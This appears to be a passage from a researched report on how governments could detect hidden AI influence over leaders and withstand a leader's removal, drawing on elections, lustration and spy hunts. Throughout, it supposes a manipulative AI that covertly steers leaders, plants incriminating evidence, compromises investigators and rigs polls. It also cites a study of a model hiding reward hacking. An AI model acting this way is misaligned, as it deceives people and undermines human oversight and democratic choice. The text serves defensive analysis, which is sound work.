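An AI can also favour a candidate when people ask it for advice. Before the Dutch election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four well-known chatbots with two established online voting tools. Its *AP warns* (2025) reports that in over 56 per cent of cases the chatbots' top recommendation was one of the same two parties, Geert Wilders's PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. For one chatbot the figure was over 80 per cent. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports that some parties hardly ever appeared, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

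The authority didn't claim that anyone had intended this, and it measured the advice rather than what voters did with it. The election result suggests the advice had limited influence, because D66, a liberal party the chatbots barely mentioned, won the most votes.

The test does show how hidden sponsorship might look to an outsider. A voter who asks once gets a reasonable answer about a party that exists, and can't tell that the chatbot gives nearly everyone the same answer. The authority could detect this only by asking many times on behalf of different voters. One of the researchers told Euronews (2025) that chatbots should refuse to give voting advice, much as they refuse to help people make weapons. Refusing would address careless bias, but an AI that wanted a particular leader could appear to comply and still choose which news about her to summarise.

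### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent with single-digit support in most polls, came first in Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. He won 23 per cent of the vote in a crowded field and had declared no campaign spending. On 4 December the president released intelligence summaries about his TikTok support. They described some 25,000 accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and one user who had paid about $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu. Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the run-off.

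Critics objected that the evidence was thin. The summaries compared the campaign to Russian operations elsewhere but included no public proof that Russia had run it and no evidence of how many votes it had swayed. Georgescu also appealed to many people angry about living costs and the main parties. Then the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced one of the TikTok campaigns to money from the National Liberal Party, which was backing a different candidate. The party said someone had hijacked its campaign. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, said courts shouldn't annul elections based on classified intelligence alone.

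Prosecutors later presented more material they said linked the online effort to Russia. They also charged Georgescu over an alleged plot after the annulment, which he denies. Even if they are right about Russia, he may not have known who was helping him, and nobody can say whether he would have come first without that help.

By then, officials had barred him from the repeat election, which Nicușor Dan won in May 2025. The suspicion of hidden support was enough to annul a result, whatever the truth about his backers. A manipulative AI could exploit such suspicion to get rid of a coalition's ablest leader. It could promote her with thousands of clumsy fake accounts and let investigators find them. Anyone vetting her would then have real evidence that the AI had secretly helped her, even though she was innocent.

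## How could leaders be checked for hidden AI influence and dependence?

A coalition that finds signs of AI help around its leader has to work out what the signs mean before it acts. She may be working for the AI, be unaware of its help, or rely too much on her AI tools. No government is known to have a procedure for telling these cases apart. The evidence on how such a procedure might work comes from lie-detector research, post-communist vetting, Cold War spy hunts and a few studies of current AI systems. Several of the checks below are only proposals.

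### Three conditions

- **Knowing collaboration:** the leader knows that she is serving the AI, whether for reward or out of fear.
- **Unknowing influence:** the AI has shaped her rise or her decisions without her realising it.
- **AI dependence:** she relies too heavily on an AI system, even if nobody is using it against her.

Czechoslovakia's 1991 law on former secret police collaborators made part of this distinction. One clause, quoted in the Czechoslovak Constitutional Court's *Pl. ÚS 1/92* (1992), barred any "conscious collaborator" from a range of public posts. It did not cover people whom the police had used without their knowledge.

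Collaboration, unknowing influence and dependence leave different evidence. A collaborator has something to hide, so investigators can look for payments, contacts and lies. A leader who is influenced without knowing it would pass even a perfect lie detector, so investigators have to examine the information that reached her. They can test for dependence by seeing what a leader can do when the AI system is switched off.

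A coalition should also respond differently to leaders who collaborate with the AI, are misled by it, or depend on it. It should remove a collaborator, but it could keep a misled leader and correct her information, and it could give a dependent leader better staff. If it treats all three as traitors, it will lose leaders it could have kept and give the others a reason to hide their mistakes.

### Building a procedure from existing parts

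| Check | Condition it mainly tests for | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Financial disclosure | Knowing collaboration | Yes, in most countries |
| Security vetting | Knowing collaboration | Yes, but often not on elected leaders |
| Records of advisers and AI tools | Unknowing influence and dependence | In part |
| Independent audit of the tools | Unknowing influence | Mainly in research |
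| Separate review of major decisions | Unknowing influence | Yes, but not as a check on AI |
| Unaided explanation | Dependence | No, for this purpose |

*Disclosure by Politicians* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2010) examined financial disclosure in 175 countries. About two-thirds had disclosure laws, but less than a third made the declarations public. Countries with public disclosure tended to have less corruption, while those with disclosure only to parliament did not, though a comparison like this can't show that publicity was the cause. Financial records can expose people whom other checks miss. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985, passed lie-detector tests in 1986 and 1991, but he had also paid $540,000 in cash for a house. If an AI rewarded a leader with good advice or friendly news coverage, she would have no payment to declare, so a coalition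 would have to ask about free services as well as money.

Security vetting covers a person's debts, associates and foreign contacts. Elected politicians are often exempt because voters, rather than officials, are supposed to decide who governs. *A Scorecard for Czech Lustration* (Williams, 1999) reports that the Czech security checks introduced in 1998 exempted members of parliament, ministers and the president but covered a clerk in the parliamentary office. A coalition could vet all the candidates before it picks a leader, so that the vetting wouldn't overrule anybody's choice.

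Existing records give only a partial account of the advice leaders receive. British government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, and American federal agencies publish inventories of the AI systems they use. Neither includes what a leader asked an AI or what it answered. The ChatGPT records that New Scientist obtained from Peter Kyle's department did include this, so such logs can be kept. A coalition's log would need to cover aides too, since a leader who never uses an AI may still read briefings written by one.

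Auditors could then test the AI tools that leaders use. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the software that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams tried to discover what was wrong with it. The three with access to its internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. A government that rents an AI from a foreign company usually has only the fourth team's level of access. Its task would also be harder, because the teams knew there was something to find and their model was much less capable than one that could fool a government.

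For major decisions, a second group could study the same question without AI, or with a system from a different company. It would have to gather its own evidence, because a biased system could already have chosen what evidence the leader saw. The CIA used a rival team in 1976, when it let an outside panel known as Team B reassess its evidence on Soviet strength. The panel reached far more alarming conclusions, many of which turned out to be exaggerated. Disagreement between the groups is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't show which group is wrong.

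A subtle bias may appear only over many decisions. Suppose an honest adviser would favour a certain partner in 50 per cent of close calls, and a biased one in 40 per cent. Over 100 close calls, an honest adviser would favour the partner 40 times or fewer only about 3 per cent of the time, so that result would be suspicious. But a coalition leader might not face 100 comparable decisions in a year.

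### Explaining a decision unaided

To test whether a leader depends on AI, a panel could choose one of her recent major decisions without warning her. She would get an hour with the original papers, but no AI and no staff. She would then have to say which options she rejected, what the best objection was and what would have changed her mind. Finally, the panel would alter an important fact, such as whether a partner country will take part, and ask what she would do now.

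University examiners question doctoral students in much the same way, and parliaments question ministers, but nobody appears to have used such a test to measure a politician's dependence on AI. One small experiment suggests that it might detect some dependence. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. In the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. But quoting an essay is very different from defending a policy, and many politicians couldn't quote speeches that human aides wrote for them.

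The changed fact may be the most useful part of the check. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and noticing failures. A leader might likewise still debate fluently after losing the ability to notice that the situation has changed.

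The test would miss a good deal. A collaborator as skilled as Azef would pass easily. So would a leader who didn't know the AI had influenced her, because she could sincerely repeat the reasons it had given her. The AI could also coach her on likely questions. And even if she passed, the coalition would still depend on the AI if her ministries could no longer work without it.

A test of whether leaders can explain their decisions without AI would fail some capable leaders. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach and colleagues, 2013) found that people rated their own understanding of policies they had opinions about lower after trying to explain step by step how those policies would work. Many leaders who had never used AI would struggle too, especially with technical decisions that they had sensibly left to specialists. Comparing a leader with her own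 earlier results would be fairer than comparing her with an ideal.

Two practices from other fields could fill some of the gaps. Hospitals rehearse working without their electronic records, and a leader's office could spend a few days each year without AI, which would test both her and her staff. Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether the operators notice them. A coalition could put a deliberate error into an AI briefing to see whether anyone caught it, as long as someone removed the error before the leader acted on it. For political leaders, both ideas are only proposals.

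### What does an AI-written speech prove?

A coalition could check a leader's speeches with software that detects AI writing, but early detectors were poor. OpenAI's tool, released in January 2023, caught 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing, and the company withdrew it that July. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on 91 essays by people taking an English exam. On average, the detectors attributed 61 per cent of the essays to AI. This error rate would matter to a coalition whose leaders often speak in a second language.

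Some later tools do much better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas found that the best commercial detector made almost no mistakes on medium and long passages, while a freely available one wrongly flagged a large share of human writing. Experienced people can also be good at recognizing AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) showed 300 articles to five people who often used AI for writing, and their majority vote misjudged only one. Accuracy could still fall with newer models, short statements or text rewritten to avoid detection.

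But even a perfect detector of AI-written text wouldn't show that an AI controls a leader. Politicians have long read out other people's words, and a leader may decide on a policy herself and use AI only for the wording. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI had written or substantially changed about 14 per cent of the text in UN press releases by late 2024, but that doesn't mean AI was making the UN's decisions. If 80 per cent of honest leaders and 80 per cent of compromised ones use AI for their speeches, knowing that a leader does so doesn't help the coalition judge whether she is compromised. A compromised leader could also avoid detection by writing her speeches herself.

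Detection is more useful for checking a specific claim. If a leader's office says a reviewer assessed a treaty without AI, but the review turns out to be AI-written, the coalition knows its second opinion wasn't independent.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

When guilt is rare, even a fairly accurate check can accuse many more innocent people than guilty ones. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with an imaginary polygraph screening of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. A polygraph records bodily signs such as heart rate while a person answers questions. The example assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90 per cent of the time. The council considered this better than polygraphs can achieve in practice.

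With a sensitive setting, 1,606 people fail, of whom eight are spies and 1,598 are loyal. With a stricter threshold for failing people, only 41 fail, but eight of the ten spies pass.

The same problem arises with a small group of leaders. Suppose an AI has compromised two out of 100 leaders, and a check catches 80 per cent of those compromised while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the rest. On average it flags about 11 people, and only about 14 per cent of them are compromised. If the AI plants evidence that doubles the false alarms, that share falls to about 7.5 per cent.

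| Screening | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph, sensitive setting | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph, strict setting | 2 of 10 | 39 | 4.9% |
| Leaders, one check | 1.6 of 2 | 9.8 | 14% |
| Leaders, one check with planted evidence | 1.6 of 2 | 19.6 | 7.5% |
| Leaders, two independent checks | 1.3 of 2 | 1.0 | 57% |

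The last row shows why a positive result should lead to another check rather than to dismissal. If everyone flagged takes a second, equally accurate check, and the coalition acts only on those who fail both, just over half of those people are compromised. However, requiring two failures misses more of the compromised people. The figure also assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently, and planted evidence could fool both. If it doubled the false alarms in each, only about 25 per cent of those who failed both would be compromised. The National Research Council thought there were good theoretical reasons to combine screening methods, but found no serious study of how well this worked.

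The meaning of a positive result depends on how many leaders are compromised as well as on how accurate the check is. An AI would have more reason to target a coalition's leaders than a foreign power has to recruit an average employee, so a larger share of them might be compromised. If 20 of the 100 leaders were, the single check would be right about two-thirds of the people it flagged. Nobody would know the real number, so members who agreed on the check's accuracy could still disagree about what a positive result meant.

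There are further reasons not to rely on lie detectors to check leaders. The 57 studies that the National Research Council used to measure accuracy all concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, and none of the subjects faced anything like the penalty for treason. Trained people may be able to beat the test. Some evidence suggests that truthful people can react as liars do when others believe they are guilty, so an AI could make an innocent leader more likely to fail by spreading rumours about her beforehand.

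The council did think that polygraphs could deter spies and prompt confessions because people believe they work. That might help a little, but only against leaders who knowingly collaborate with the AI.

### Vetting with the secret police's own files

After 1989, several Central European countries checked whether people in public life had worked with the communist secret police. This vetting, known as lustration, is probably the nearest precedent for searching a political class for hidden ties to an opponent. The Czech version relied on the files of the StB, Czechoslovakia's secret police. Williams counts 303,504 screenings between 1991 and 1997, of which 15,166 (5 per cent) were positive.

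Many of those results were doubtful. Early estimates suggested that half of them concerned "candidates", people whom an StB officer had marked for possible recruitment. Of 1,251 candidate cases the StB closed in 1989, only a third ended with an agreement to inform. If that was typical, roughly a third of the early positive results concerned people who had never agreed to inform. An appeal commission overturned half of the 580 verdicts it studied, and in November 1992 the constitutional court removed candidates from the law.

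Hundreds of people also went to court over their results, and the interior ministry lost at least 80 per cent of those cases. People with strong cases were presumably more likely to sue, so this doesn't mean 80 per cent of the results were wrong. The ministry also lost because someone had destroyed the original documents and the court wouldn't accept microfilm copies, so some of those who won may have been informers.

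Secret police files can contain forgeries. Jan Vaněček got his name removed from the list of collaborators with the StB, the Czechoslovak secret police, after showing that someone had forged his signature on a report, according to Radio Prague's *Interior Ministry ordered to remove a name from StB collaborators list*. StB officers also padded their files with innocent people to meet quotas. In Poland, former officials have described how the secret police faked documents to make opposition members look like informers.

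Lech Wałęsa, who led Poland's Solidarity movement and later became president, was the target of such forgeries. A court cleared him of collaboration in 2000 after finding that the secret police had faked papers about him. In 2016 another file turned up at the home of a former communist interior minister, and handwriting experts concluded that Wałęsa had signed an agreement to inform in 1970. He says this agreement is forged too, and the earlier fakes make his claim easier to believe.

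Official bodies can also contradict one another. Slovakia's archive institute says its files show that the Czech politician Andrej Babiš was an agent of the StB, the communist-era secret police, called "Bureš" from 1982. Babiš has always denied this, and some of the files no longer exist, according to WTOP's *Former Czech Premier Andrej Babis loses case on collaborating with communist-era secret* (2023). In October 2024 Slovakia's interior ministry conceded in a settlement that the StB had registered him wrongly and that he hadn't knowingly cooperated, TASR's *Interior Ministry Reaches Settlement in Dispute with Andrej Babis* (2024) reports. The institute replied a day later that he was still listed as an agent and that the settlement didn't bind it, according to TASR's *UPN* (2024). Babiš became Czech prime minister again in December 2025.

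It is hard to say whether vetting protected Czech democracy because, as Williams points out, nobody had assessed the threat beforehand. One investigation found that no more than about 100 people had lost leading positions through vetting by 1995. Williams credits the vetting law with reducing public denunciations by replacing them with a confidential process that people could appeal.

That benefit was limited for the highest posts because the law didn't cover elected politicians. According to Kosař's *Lustration and Lapse of Time* (2008), both camps in the 2008 presidential contest between Václav Klaus and Jan Švejnar misused incomplete StB files against each other. After Klaus won, there were claims that someone had secured a decisive vote by threatening to reveal a legislator's past.

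Giziński (2013) writes in *Unread files* that no Central European country considers its vetting a full success, and that the most obvious reason nearly everywhere is the lack of complete and credible documents. A coalition investigating an AI could have the same problem, because many of the relevant records might be on systems the AI could alter, and the AI could leave behind an incriminating file on every leader it wanted to remove.

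### Angleton's search for Soviet agents

James Angleton ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974. He had good reason to suspect that the Soviet Union had agents inside the CIA, because it had placed them in other Western services for decades. But he came to depend on one source, Anatoli Golitsyn, a defector from the KGB, the Soviet security service. Golitsyn's claims grew more fantastic, and Angleton accepted a theory that even the quarrel between the Soviet Union and China was a trick.

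A search for hidden influence can accuse an innocent person and miss the guilty one, as happened in Norway. In 1965 the authorities arrested Ingeborg Lygren, a secretary in the intelligence service, after suspicions that came from Golitsyn and Angleton. She was innocent. The spy was another secretary, Gunvor Haavik, and because suspicion had fallen on Lygren, Haavik was free to keep spying for twelve more years, until her arrest in 1977.

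At the CIA, the search damaged the careers of loyal officers. According to a commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1992), it eventually turned on the people running it, and suspicion fell on David Murphy, the head of the Soviet division, Angleton himself, and William Colby, the CIA's director. The commentary also claims that operations against the Soviet Union virtually halted. In *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors*, Robarge (2009), then a CIA historian, considers that overstated but agrees that Angleton did more harm than good. An internal study released by the CIA (2019) claims only that Angleton's theory hindered the recruitment of new sources and made officers distrust good information from existing ones, but it couldn't examine the full extent of the harm.

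In Angleton's favour, only one Soviet agent is known to have been inside the CIA while he ran counterintelligence, though Robarge questions how much credit he deserves for that. There is no good evidence that Moscow sent Golitsyn to cause trouble, although the Soviet Union benefited from the CIA's suspicion.

France did plan something similar during Algeria's war of independence. In 1958 an intelligence officer, Paul-Alain Léger, let a young nationalist see faked letters suggesting that members of the movement in the Kabylia region were secretly working for France, then let her return there. The regional commander, Amirouche Aït Hamouda, had her tortured and began to purge his own ranks. Estimates of the dead range from hundreds to several thousand. If an AI could persuade a coalition's leaders to purge one another, it wouldn't need to compromise them.

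### Who checks the checkers?

Whoever runs the checks is an obvious target, because a compromised investigator could clear the AI's allies and accuse its enemies. Even the suspicion that an investigator is compromised can do damage. According to Times Higher Education's *Eyewitness*, Václav Grulich resigned as Czech interior minister after claims that a former instructor at an academy for officers of the StB, the communist-era secret police, had supervised the office investigating communist crimes.

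Any investigator could be compromised, so a coalition can avoid relying on just one. Suppose each investigator has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised. If three investigators from rival countries decide by majority, the chance that at least two are compromised is about 3 per cent, assuming that the AI's success with one doesn't help it with the others. The coalition would lose most of that protection if all three used the same AI system to read the evidence. A team from a different set of countries could also put the investigators through the same checks as the leaders.

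Separating investigation from judgment would also help. Angleton compiled files outside the CIA's normal records and held back information he thought was false, which made it hard for anyone to test his reasoning. A coalition could require investigators to keep all their evidence, including any that contradicts their suspicions, in a common record and present it to a separate panel.

**Privacy** matters for security as well as for rights. A file on a leader's debts, friendships, medical problems and questions to an AI would be very useful to a blackmailer, and the manipulative AI could use it to influence her if it gained access. Investigators should collect only what bears on the three conditions, keep it on paper or on isolated machines, and destroy it when she leaves office. Logs of her conversations with an AI could stay sealed unless another check raised a specific concern. Sealing them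 would slow investigations, but leaders who expected strangers to read every question might switch to private tools that nobody logged.

**Appeal** requires that the accused can see enough of the case to answer it. In *Turek v. Slovakia* (2006), a case at the European Court of Human Rights, a man was contesting his StB file. Slovak courts expected him to show that the StB had broken its own secret rules, which only the state could read. The European court ruled that this put "an unrealistic and excessive burden" on him, according to Lexploria, a legal research service. A coalition would sometimes have good reasons to keep evidence secret, such as protecting an informant. Britain's partial remedy is to use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who can see secret evidence and challenge it for the accused, though they usually can't discuss it with her afterwards.

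An appeal also has to be quick. Jan Kavan, a Czech politician accused of collaboration in 1991, cleared his name in January 1996 and later became foreign minister. A coalition leader who had to wait five years would lose her post long before she was cleared. The panel could meet within days, and a deputy could countersign her decisions in the meantime.

**Purges** become more likely when emergency powers of investigation have no end date. The Czech vetting law was meant to last five years, but parliament extended it in 1995 and removed the time limit in 2000, overriding President Václav Havel's veto both times. A coalition could set an expiry date for its investigators' powers, as it could for its leader's. It could also limit how many leaders investigators can suspend at once, so that planted evidence against many leaders couldn't remove them all together.

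It could also rule that a government that accuses the leader can't supply her replacement. This rule wouldn't deter an AI, which might not care who came next, but a rival government that received the AI's planted evidence would have less to gain from using it.

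## Can a coalition survive the loss of its leader, or do without one?

An AI that can't discredit or win over a coalition's leader may still remove her, and the coalition may have to suspend her while it investigates. The evidence on what happens next comes from elections in which a stand-in replaced an excluded candidate, a continuing fight over Turkey's opposition, research on armed groups, and two protest movements. None of these cases involved an AI opponent.

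### Three stand-ins

In May 2020 the Belarusian authorities jailed Siarhei Tsikhanouski, a video blogger who wanted to run against President Alexander Lukashenko. His wife, Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, a former English teacher with no political experience, registered as a candidate in his place. Election officials kept two stronger contenders off the ballot, and in July their campaigns joined hers. She promised mainly to free political prisoners and hold a new election, so nobody who backed her had to give up their own ambitions for long.

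Senegal's Constitutional Court rejected opposition leader Ousmane Sonko's candidacy because of a defamation conviction. His colleague Bassirou Diomaye Faye ran in his place in 2024 with the slogan "Diomaye mooy Sonko", Wolof for "Diomaye is Sonko". Both men were in jail until ten days before the vote, according to The Citizen's *Senegal president sacks PM Sonko, dissolves government after months of friction*.

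María Corina Machado won the Venezuelan opposition's primary in 2023 with over 90 per cent of the vote, but the government barred her from running. Her first substitute couldn't register either. The opposition then settled on Edmundo González, a retired diplomat whom few Venezuelans knew, and Machado campaigned for him across the country.

| | Stand-in's official share | Other evidence about the vote | Who held power afterwards |
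|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus, 2020 | 10% | Counts from some polling stations had her ahead | Lukashenko |
| Senegal, 2024 | 54% | None needed, as the losers conceded | Faye |
| Venezuela, 2024 | 43% | Tally sheets published by the opposition gave him 67% | Nicolás Maduro |

Votes passed to the stand-ins surprisingly well, probably because the excluded leaders or their campaigns could still tell supporters whom to choose. But taking power depended on who controlled the vote count and the security forces. Tsikhanouskaya left for Lithuania within days of the election, and huge protests failed to remove Lukashenko. González went into exile in Spain. Even when American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. By early December, no date had been set for a new election, according to The Rio Times' *Machado Says Venezuela Could Vote in July* (2026).

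Authority within the movement was harder to pass on than votes. Caracol Radio's *¿Qué se sabe de las elecciones presidenciales en Venezuela?* (2026) reports that a new Venezuelan coalition of nine organisations wants Machado as the next candidate, although González is the one who says he won in 2024. He doesn't seem to be resisting. He and Machado backed a vote on 24 July 2027 in a joint statement described in TVN's *Machado y González respaldan plan para elecciones presidenciales en Venezuela*. Having no office to defend may make it easier for him to step back. Tsikhanouskaya, by contrast, acquired authority of her own and was still leading the exiled opposition when Lukashenko released her husband in June 2025.

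In Senegal, Faye got the presidency while much of the party stayed loyal to Sonko. Faye made Sonko prime minister, but the two quarrelled over policy and who was in charge. The Standard's *Senegal's president sacks PM after months of tensions* points out that a president can dismiss even a popular prime minister by decree, and Faye did so in May 2026. Four days later, members of parliament elected Sonko speaker with 132 of 165 votes, according to Noude's *Sénégal : Ousmane Sonko évoque la démission de Diomaye Faye* (2026). In late November, Sonko said that either Faye should resign or the assembly should be dissolved. Faye replied that he wouldn't dissolve it to suit other people, allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026) reports.

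Suspending a leader over a suspicious recording could create the same split. The stand-in would have the powers of the post, while the suspended leader might keep most of the followers. An AI that wanted two rival heads in one coalition might prefer a long suspension to an outright dismissal. Members could limit this risk by deciding beforehand when a stand-in's powers end and whether the suspended leader gets the post back if an investigation clears her.

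### Turkey's opposition loses its candidate and its party

Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul whom the Table of Six passed over in 2023, is now President Erdoğan's main rival. In March 2025 Istanbul University annulled the university degree he needs to become president. Police detained him the next day, and he has been in jail since, awaiting trial on corruption charges. His party, the Republican People's Party (CHP), still held its vote and named him its presidential candidate. By the party's count, around 15 million people took part, most of them not members.

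On 21 May 2026 a court in Ankara annulled the CHP's 2023 congress over alleged vote-buying, removed the party's chairman, Özgür Özel, and reinstated Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, whom Özel had defeated there. Hürriyet Daily News' *Court annuls CHP convention, restores Kılıçdaroğlu leadership* reports that the heads of all 81 provincial branches had backed Özel. A lower court had dismissed the same lawsuit in October 2025 because the party had re-elected Özel in the meantime, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish court suspends CHP leadership, reinstates former chairman Kılıçdaroğlu*.

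Özel lost the name and organisation of the CHP, Turkey's oldest party, when a court reinstated its former leader. He left and founded the New Party on 24 July, and about 90 members of parliament followed him. Most of the CHP's voters did too, judging by the polls in Internazionale's *Nuova sfida a Erdoğan* (2026). The CHP fell from 30.9 per cent in June to 5.5 per cent in November, while the New Party had 25.4 per cent, about four points behind Erdoğan's party. Two later polls in Asharq Al-Awsat's *تركيا* put the New Party narrowly ahead, one by 30.3 to 28.3 per cent and the other by 18.6 to 18.3, with many respondents undecided or planning to boycott.

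It is less clear whether İmamoğlu can run. On 18 November a court sentenced him to two years and one month in prison over the 2023 congress and banned him from politics, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Court hands prison term, political ban on İmamoğlu over CHP 2023 congress*. The next day, Turkey's top administrative court upheld the annulment of his diploma. On 30 November, a Brussels university announced that he had earned a new degree while in prison, and prosecutors opened a forgery investigation.

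Reports differ on whether Turkey's Higher Education Council must recognise the new degree for it to count. The Irish Times' *Jailed Istanbul mayor gets Belgian degree* (2026) says that it must, while Bianet's *İmamoğlu obtains degree while in prison, prosecutors launch forgery probe* says that the council exempts graduates of the world's top 400 universities, which include this one. Arab News' *Jailed Erdogan rival gets new degree, reviving presidential hopes* reports that the prison service denies İmamoğlu studied at all, while Özel says he personally brought the coursework into the prison. Even a valid degree wouldn't lift the political ban.

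The New Party has an informal list of replacements. Özel said in October that he would run if no other contender, including Ankara's mayor, Mansur Yavaş, was left and polls showed him leading (Hürriyet Daily News, *Özel says he may run for president if no other candidate*). A known replacement makes jailing the leader less worthwhile, but the government also knows whom to go after next. The pro-government Daily Sabah reports that Özel may lose his parliamentary immunity over a new indictment (*Turkish opposition leader keeps pushing for early election*). He also admits that the New Party might not qualify in time for an early election. The regular election is due in May 2028, so nobody knows yet whether the opposition's voters would accept a third choice.

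Delegates at the New Party's convention in November watched an AI-made video of İmamoğlu, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *New Party reelects Özel at inaugural convention*. This was an understandable way to keep a jailed candidate in view. But supporters who get used to AI-made versions of an absent leader may find it harder to recognise a forged order from him, and he can't easily appear in public to deny it while he is in prison.

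### What happens to armed groups

Political scientists have measured what happens when groups lose their leaders, but mostly for groups that fight or use terrorism. Jordan (2009), in *When Heads Roll*, examined 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which leaders were killed or captured. She found that losing a leader this way didn't make groups more likely to collapse, and that targeting leaders could backfire against older, larger or religious groups.

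Two later studies found that removing leaders does work. *Targeting Top Terrorists* (Price, 2012) followed 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008. Groups that lost a leader were more likely to end, especially young groups. *Does Decapitation Work?* (Johnston, 2012) examined 118 attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders. Governments were more likely to defeat the insurgents after a successful attempt than after a failed one.

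The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Jordan looked for a collapse soon after the leader's removal, whereas Price counted a group's end no matter how long it took. Johnston studied the outcomes of wars, which a government can win even if remnants of the group survive.

They also make different comparisons. Suppose losing a leader raises the chance of collapse from 30 to 40 per cent for a tough group and from 80 to 90 per cent for a fragile one. If governments remove the leaders of 80 out of 100 tough groups and 20 out of 100 fragile ones, half of the groups that lose leaders will collapse, compared with 70 per cent of the others. Removal then appears to make collapse less likely, even though it made collapse more likely for both kinds of group. Johnston reduces this problem by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, because luck often decides whether a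 bomb or a raid reaches its target.

These results may not apply to a coalition of governments. Price argues that terrorist leaders are unusually hard to replace because their groups work in secret and depend on personal loyalty. Governments have staff, budgets and rules for filling vacancies. But a new coalition would have had little time to develop its own, so the finding about young groups is a reason for concern.

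Poland's Solidarity is a closer parallel because it was a mass movement that mostly avoided violence. The government interned Lech Wałęsa and thousands of others when it imposed martial law in December 1981. The following April, activists still at large set up an underground commission with a member for each main region. Police caught the member for Lower Silesia, Władysław Frasyniuk, that October. They caught his successor a month later and the next successor in the spring, but the commission carried on. Solidarity survived, but it didn't reach government until 1989, and a coalition facing an AI that was growing stronger might not have eight years.

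### Hong Kong's movement without leaders

In 2019, protesters in Hong Kong opposed a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. They avoided having leaders, partly because courts had jailed leaders of the 2014 protests. They used an online forum and the messaging app Telegram to propose and vote on tactics. The government suspended the bill in June and later withdrew it.

The movement had no leader to bribe or disgrace, but some people still mattered more than others. Police arrested the administrator of a large Telegram group in June, and protesters depended on platforms that an attacker could disrupt. The movement was also easy to infiltrate. In August the police confirmed that officers had disguised themselves as protesters, and soon afterwards a crowd at the airport tied up two men it suspected of being mainland agents. One turned out to be a reporter for a Chinese state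 newspaper. An AI could provoke similar suspicion with a few well-timed accusations.

The Hong Kong protesters agreed on five demands, as signers of a public letter can agree on a text. But nobody had the authority to settle for four of them, or to promise that the protests would stop in return. This may not have mattered much, since Beijing showed little sign of wanting a bargain. The pandemic and the national security law of June 2020 ended the large protests. A coalition of governments could hardly work without anyone in authority, because if its members had to shut down data centres at the same time, somebody would have to choose when.

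### How Nepal's protesters settled on Sushila Karki

Nepal's young protesters also started without a leader, but they needed one within days. Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned on 9 September 2025 after a deadly crackdown on protests against corruption and a social media ban. By 12 September the president had appointed Sushila Karki, a 73-year-old former chief justice, as interim prime minister, according to OPB's *How Gen Z-led protests put Nepal’s 1st female prime minister in power* (2025).

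In between, protesters debated candidates on a server on the chat platform Discord. Tech Policy Press's *Nepal's Gen Z used TikTok and Discord to win a historic election* reports that 7,586 of the server's 154,300 members voted in a poll and that Karki won with 50 per cent. Fewer than one member in 20 took part, and the members lived in several countries, so the poll can't show what Nepalis as a whole wanted.

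It did give the protesters one name to put forward. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Nepal elects its first female prime minister on Discord* describes how military leaders and the president accepted it as a legitimate way out of the crisis. Balendra Shah, Kathmandu's popular mayor, also endorsed Karki. She was well known, had a reputation for fighting corruption and was to serve only until an election in March 2026, so she resembled the compromise figures in Chile, Kenya and Malaysia. But a poll doesn't make an appointment lawful, and Nepal's constitution provides for a prime minister from parliament. Gupta's *The Birth of Modern Democracy at a Constitutional Cost* criticises the way she took office.

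Automated accounts could have influenced such a poll cheaply. Karki's half of the vote came to about 3,800. If the runner-up had 1,900, someone with 1,900 extra accounts could have forced a tie. The campaign for Georgescu in Romania reportedly used many times that number. An attacker who can watch the count knows how many votes to add. There is no good evidence that this happened in Nepal. The president and the army provided some protection because they could have refused an unknown winner. But they would have had little reason to refuse a respectable winner whom an AI preferred.

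Chatbots seem to have played a smaller part than some headlines suggest. Charter 97's *The Times* (2025), which summarises a British newspaper's report, says that the protesters delegated the choice to ChatGPT. The Morning Telegraph, citing the same report, says ChatGPT supplied a shortlist of four and weighed their strengths and weaknesses. Besides Karki and Shah, the list included Sagar Dhakal, an engineer, and Sumana Shrestha, a former education minister. Both accounts rely on one newspaper, so they don't confirm each other. People still debated and voted, so they probably consulted ChatGPT rather than delegating the choice to it.

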